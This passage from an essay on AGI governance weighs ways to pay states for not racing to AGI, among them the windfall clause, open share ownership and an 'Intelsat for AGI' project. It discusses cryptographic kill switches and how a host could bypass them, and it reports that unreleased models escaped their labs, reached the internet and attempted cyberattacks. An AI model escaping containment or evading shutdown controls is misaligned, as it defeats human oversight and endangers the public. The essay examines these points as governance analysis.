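O'Keefe and colleagues base the donation on a company's profits as a share of world output. The company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of any profits above that. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they estimate world output at $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Even a company whose profits equalled world output would donate only 47% of them.

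The promise costs a company little if it is made early. If a company had a 1% chance of such profits in 2060 and every year afterwards, its expected donations would be worth about $650 million today, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues think American law would allow this, because courts judge a company's decisions by what it could expect at the time. The stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 later brought him over $5.3 billion before tax, but they were reasonable pay when the company was small.

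The clause works poorly as compensation for restraint, though, because a rival state would receive its part of the donations whether or not it raced. The state would therefore need around half the gains before they gave it a strong reason to stop. The clause is better suited to making states less afraid of losing the race.

Bostrom's proposal is closer to what already exists, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. He would encourage foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, to invest on a large scale. A country with stakes in all the leading companies would gain whichever one won, and could pool its risk without a treaty. Bostrom also argues that ownership would be less unequal than under an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He puts worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality)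 to 1 (one person owns everything), and an American project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

An investor who pays the full expected value of a share gains nothing on average. Buying shares can therefore compensate a state for stopping only if they sell for less than that, and our state, with a wealth of 100, could afford few of them. The basic design also doesn't require investors to stop racing. Bostrom accepts that investment alone would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

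### What "Intelsat for AGI" would offer

MacAskill's plan pays countries for restraint most directly. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy in, and companies could buy in without getting votes. A country that stayed outside would be in good standing if it didn't train models above 10²⁷ operations without permission and refrained from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. It would then receive some equity, access to the project's AI and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that kept racing would lose all trade related to AI.

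Half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half in proportion to population. With about 200 countries, even the smallest would get about 0.025%. A state with a one-in-100,000 chance of being first needs only 0.001% to give up that chance, even if it values every unit equally, so it would get 25 times what it needs.

China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get a little under 0.9% without buying any shares. In the running example, that would satisfy a state with logarithmic utility only if its chance of winning was below about 13%. A state that counted every unit equally would be satisfied only if its chance was below 0.9%. China is one of the two countries most likely to win the race, so it would probably want more, which it would have to buy from the 23% on sale. The plan therefore seems to offer too little to the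 country whose restraint matters most, while giving generous shares to countries that were never likely to build AGI first. The promise about sovereignty and the threat of losing trade would have to make up the difference.

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it wouldn't join otherwise. He expects the country to value the other members' money, talent and supplies, especially the equipment from the Netherlands and elsewhere abroad that is needed to make advanced chips. Members could also threaten to withhold those supplies or sell them to China. Such threats look unlikely now, but he thinks countries would be willing to take much stronger measures if they believed an intelligence explosion was near.

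### Money, access or the means to build AI

According to Dennis and colleagues, money is the most flexible thing to share because recipients can spend it on whatever they need. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. But voters may object. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

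Access to AI lets countries benefit directly and is easy to withdraw, but it also spreads dangerous capabilities. Its value as compensation also depends on its price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. If competition keeps cutting prices, most users might get much of the benefit without any agreement, and access would then be worth little as compensation.

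Sharing chips, data or research methods helps countries build AI that suits their languages and needs. But it can backfire as payment for restraint, because, as Dennis and colleagues warn, better technology might persuade a lagging state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. If such help doubled our state's chance of winning to 20%, the smallest share it would accept to hold back would rise from 0.6% to 1.5% with logarithmic utility, and from 10% to 20% if every unit counted equally. A buyer would do better to share profits or give access it can monitor.

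### Can states divide power as easily as money?

Shares work less well if a state wants to be stronger than its rival. Suppose each state cares only about the logarithm of the ratio of its wealth to the other's. Our state, with its 10% chance, would then demand 1.5% of the prize and the rival 98.5%, which together use up the whole prize. Any gain for one state is an equal loss for the other, so sharing can't make both better off, however risky the race is. Bostrom similarly distinguishes wishes that depend on having more than others from those that don't. Owning ten solar systems instead of a thousand galaxies would still satisfy almost any wish of the second kind, but some states will care about having more than others.

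Votes are also harder to divide than profits. In MacAskill's plan, the American 52% would decide most questions. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67%, so if they agreed, the other shareholders couldn't stop them even by voting as a bloc. A country with 20% of the equity would receive 20% of the profits but might have no power. To give it some protection, the members could require its consent for specific decisions, such as the military use of AGI.

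Export controls are a further problem. Bostrom thinks the United States, as host, might keep the most capable AI from other countries for security reasons. A rival might therefore continue its own project even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect its property. In the original Intelsat, member countries shared the profits and had votes roughly in line with their investment and use, but the Soviet Union and its allies still built a separate system, Intersputnik.

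A state that wants only safety and prosperity should be easier to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if one country became rich enough, 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether the country gave anything would then matter far more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They also argue that fairness requires giving everyone a share, because a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear the risk of a disaster too.

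### Leaving a race or stopping everyone

A share pays only if someone builds AGI. It can induce our state to leave the race while a rival or a joint project continues, but it can't fund a permanent global halt, which would leave no gains to share. Designs that depend on shares may even bring AGI sooner. MacAskill's project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts the faster pace because he thinks a large lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous moments.

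A share of AGI's gains can compensate states for a delay, as long as they expect to build AGI in the end. Suppose both states in the example wait and then build AGI together instead of racing now. At a discount rate of 5%, a prize of 10,000 that arrives in ten years is worth about 6,140 today. With logarithmic utility, the two states need a total of about 6,325 to give up an immediate race, so they could agree to wait just over nine years. With a utility function of −1/x, they need only 829 and could wait about 51 years.

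If the states value every unit equally, they need the whole 10,000 and won't wait at all unless racing is dangerous. A 15% risk of disaster from racing lowers the total they need to about 8,470, so they would accept a delay of a little over three years if the joint project is completely safe. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades, so a share could compensate states for all of it only if they value extra wealth little or see a high risk in racing.

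The parties could also share the profits from whatever AI a halt still allowed. Those profits would exist during the halt but might be far smaller than the gains from AGI. If some states demanded more than those profits to give up AGI permanently, buyers would again have to raise the money from today's economy.

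## Would a promised share be believed?

A state that holds back in exchange for a share of AGI's gains gives up its chance of winning now but would be paid years later, when the winner has AGI and no longer needs the other state's restraint. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would like fails because one side will later gain by breaking it.

### Bargains that shift power

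Fearon and Powell use commitment problems to explain why states sometimes fight when a deal would leave both better off. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to hand over a few small islands that the Soviet Union wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the stronger position to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

Powell argues that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power. In the earlier example, war would destroy a fifth of the prize, so fighting is worth 40% of it to each of two equal states. Suppose one of them will have a 90% chance of winning if it waits a year. It could then expect 72% from fighting, so it won't leave the other more than 28%, whatever it promised. The other state therefore does better to fight now, although both would prefer a lasting split of 55 to 45. To prevent the war, the rising state would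 have to hand over at least a sixth of the prize at once, in a form it could never take back.

AGI looks like a severe case. If it brought a decisive advantage, power could shift further and faster than in any earlier rivalry. Countries that break treaties or default on debts usually suffer because others retaliate or stop lending to them, but a dominant state could ignore both. The state that held back couldn't restart the race after being cheated, because the other state would already have won. And the winner can't hand over a sixth of AGI's gains in advance, because those gains don't exist yet.

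A promised share is easier to believe if Fearon is right that AGI would not let anyone conquer a nuclear power, because the winner would still have to trade with other countries and fear their weapons. But this means a share is most believable when the prize is modest, which is also when a fixed payment might have been enough.

Even a detailed treaty may leave the hardest bargaining until after power has shifted. The draft treaty in Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" is interim, and members would have to agree on permanent terms no later than five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. The other members could then be negotiating with a United States far stronger than when it signed.

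### How likely must payment be?

Write *k* for our state's estimate of the chance that the winner pays the promised share *s*. If the rival is sure to build AGI and an unpaid state keeps its 100, ours will hold back when

k · u(w + sV) + (1 − k) · u(w) ≥ p · u(w + V) + (1 − p) · u(w)

k ≥ p · [u(w + V) − u(w)] / [u(w + sV) − u(w)].

The table shows the chance of payment below which our state, with its 10% chance of winning 10,000, would rather race.

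| Promised share | Every unit counts equally | ln(x) | −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | races even if sure of payment | 67% | 20% |
| 5% | races even if sure of payment | 26% | 12% |
| 10% | 100% | 19% | 11% |
| 20% | 50% | 15% | 10.4% |
| 37% | 27% | 13% | 10.2% |

A state that values every unit equally and has a 10% chance of winning everything would need to be certain of payment to accept a promised 10% share. The rival could promise 20% to make up for an even chance of default, but a bigger promise is also more tempting to break. A state with logarithmic utility needs much less trust. If the chance of payment is below 10%, no share is large enough, because the state would do better to take its 10% chance of winning everything.

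Being cheated may also leave a state worse off than losing the race. Suppose a state that raced and lost would keep its 100 because it had stayed close behind, while one that held back and was cheated would end up with 10. For a promised share of 10%, the threshold then rises from 19% to 59% with logarithmic utility, and from 11% to 92% with −1/x. The most cautious state therefore needs the most assurance that the promise will be kept, even though it asks for the least money.

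The winner may also be most likely to refuse to share when the most is at stake. In the fat-tailed version of the running example, suppose it would share the ordinary gain of 1,000 but keep all of the rare gain of 901,000, because only the rare gain would make it dominant. A promised 10% share is then worth 99 to our state instead of 1,000. Even a promise of the whole prize would be worth only 990, so a state that values every unit equally would race. For a state with logarithmic utility, the smallest acceptable share rises only from 2.2% to 2.8%.

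### What would the winner lose by refusing?

A winner that owes 1,000 will pay if it would lose more than that by refusing. It might, for example, lose property abroad. Bostrom suggests that if the United States broke its word, other governments could, as a last resort, seize data centres and other assets that an AGI company kept on their territory.

A fixed penalty, like a fixed payment, doesn't grow with the prize. If our state could seize assets worth 500 and the winner owed it 10% of the gains, the winner would profit from breaking the promise whenever AGI yielded more than 5,000. Our state would also have to dare to seize the assets of a much stronger state. An effective penalty has to grow with the prize, so it must threaten the AGI itself.

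The promise might be more believable if extra wealth matters less and less to the winner, because it would lose little by paying. With logarithmic utility, paying 1,000 out of 10,000 would take away only about 2% of the utility the winner gained from AGI, and with −1/x utility, about 0.1%. A small concern for its reputation might then be enough to make it pay. But this wouldn't help if the winner cared about staying ahead of its rivals, since paying them would strengthen them.

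### Can property rights protect a share?

The parties could issue equity before anyone builds AGI. To break its promise, the winner would then have to confiscate shares that foreigners already owned, which is more conspicuous than failing to pay. A holder who lost confidence could also sell early, though the price would reflect buyers' doubts.

Bostrom would rely on property rights because courts, governments and investors already know how they work. He thinks they may be more robust and quicker to set up than a scheme invented for AGI. Politicians and rich families at home and abroad who owned shares in the AGI companies would also have a personal reason to oppose confiscation, which could endanger their other property too. Bostrom compares this to multinationals taking on prominent local families as co-investors before building in countries with unreliable courts.

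Bostrom doesn't think ordinary law would be enough. American arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people relative to its value, might be blamed for mass unemployment and could be enormously rich, so it would be a tempting target. He therefore wants the United States to renounce nationalisation, special punitive taxes and forced sales by foreign shareholders, ideally in laws and treaties. Companies could also hold some of their intellectual property through overseas firms, as oil and mining companies do.

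Critics reply that many governments don't protect foreign owners reliably, and that even the American government may be unable to bind itself to a promise. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion takeover of the AI start-up Manus after the companies had completed it, according to Bloomberg's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Bostrom answers that weak property rights make his model less likely to come about but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American government bonds shows that investors still trust the United States. The comparison with bonds is not very reassuring, because governments repay their debts largely so that they can borrow again, and a state with AGI might never need to borrow again.

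Another criticism is that open investment does nothing to bring about a pause. Bostrom agrees that a pause would need a different proposal. The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that governments don't currently tax people for adding to that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them later for following the incentives they had. He would accept higher taxes, though nothing close to 100%. Wei Dai's objection also applies to compensation, because a state that raced and a state that stopped would collect the same dividend on each share.

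### Who could switch the AGI off?

Shared control over the computers could put everything the winner stands to gain at risk. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The machines would stop if too few messages arrived. In his example, stopping them would take two-thirds of the keyholders. With nine keyholders, six would have to withhold their messages, so four that sided with the winner could keep the machines running.

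A high threshold makes honest enforcement harder, but if the threshold is so low that one country could stop an AGI worth 10,000 by itself, that country might extort far more than its agreed 10%. The winner could also try to get round the switches. It would physically control the data centres on its own soil, where engineers might replace the parts that check for messages, and it could build new centres without those parts. The keyholders would therefore have to act quickly, while the machines still depended on them.

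MacAskill also proposes that the project encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founding members, if technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would stop the United States from taking a stored model for itself. But a model needs its weights in usable form while it runs, so whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy them. The American companies that did the training would also know how to train a replacement.

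The plan puts half of the project's data centres in the United States and spreads the rest among the other founders. If the American government broke the agreement, it would lose access to the half held abroad, and this loss would grow with AGI's value. The remaining half might still be enough to build a dominant lead. Placing more centres abroad would improve the protection, but it would also give other states the means to race.

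Only the founders hold these safeguards, and MacAskill presumes that China wouldn't be one of them because the United States would refuse. A country that stopped training frontier models in return for equity would have no switch and no piece of the weights, so it would have to trust Japan or Germany to confront the United States on its behalf.

### Paying in stages

Paying in stages works best before AGI exists. A state with logarithmic utility would hold back for a fixed payment of 59, but if it received the whole sum at once, it could spend the money on racing. If the buyer instead paid about 6 a year for ten years, each time after inspectors confirmed that the state was still holding back, neither side could gain more than about 6 by cheating on the payments.

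Once one side has AGI, the other has no restraint left to withhold, and instalments lose their force. The recipients would be safer if they controlled something the winner still needed, such as permission for the next training run or the equipment for the next generation of chips. (MacAskill also mentions stages, but only for selling equity to pay for successive training runs.)

An early payment can make a later share easier to accept. If our state, with logarithmic utility, received 30 in advance as well as a promise of 10%, it would hold back as long as it saw at least a 9% chance that the winner would keep the promise. Without the advance, it would need to see at least a 19% chance. This assumes that the winner couldn't take back the 30.

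### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a host government can cut off access to AI. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign governments, companies and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access*. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

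The government cited national security but did not publish its specific reasons. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The company restored access on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce".

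This is weak evidence that Washington would confiscate a foreign share of AGI's profits, since the controls lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's investors kept their shares. But it is strong evidence that access to someone else's AI is poor compensation. The government needed no new law to issue the order, which applied to allies as well as rivals. A country that had stopped training frontier models under MacAskill's plan would have none of its own to fall back on if it lost access to the project's.

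### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that unreleased models had recently escaped their companies' closed environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

Later that month the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*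 (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but it lists no rules. Trump said both leaders supported safety regulations. Before the meeting, he had told a summit audience that the United States opposed "globalist regulation", according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

The clearest commitment was about weapons. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

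These announcements don't offer either country money or a share of AGI's gains, and they don't require either to stop. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

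Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. If they are right, a larger share of the profits wouldn't be enough, because under MacAskill's plan China would come second however much of the available equity it bought. It would probably insist on equal limits, or at least on its own keys to the data centres and a veto over military uses. Bostrom thinks China might be more willing to give up its own AGI projects for a joint intergovernmental one than for an equal stake in an American company. But he considers it a remote prospect that both countries would give up their own projects for a joint one.

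### Threats alongside payments

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes a related case for export controls. He expects Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in bad faith, and argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" will change Beijing's calculations.

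A threat can reduce both the payment and the trust a state needs. Suppose losing access to chips would halve our state's chance of winning, from 10% to 5%. The smallest share it would accept falls from 10% to 5% if it counts every unit equally, and from 0.6% to about 0.3% with logarithmic utility. The chance of payment it requires also halves. For a promised share of 10%, that chance falls from 100% to 50% in the first case and from 19% to about 10% in the second.

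But a threat has its own commitment problem, because the other state has to believe that it will escape the penalty if it complies. New chip restrictions just before a friendly summit make this harder to believe. Threats can also lose their force over time. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, which would leave the United States some time to use the threat. The Iranian surveys suggest that threats, like offers of money, can also anger people who hold a technology sacred.

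Any long-term promise would also have to outlast the leaders who made it. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Even the trade truce that the two countries had agreed to maintain ran only until January 10, 2027. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, suggested that progress on easier subjects such as farm trade could build trust.

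The same approach could work for AI. The two governments could start with equal, verifiable limits for a year or two, with each side delivering benefits as the other complies. China would have little reason to give up its own frontier AI for a share payable after AGI arrives unless it could also stop an American AGI from running.
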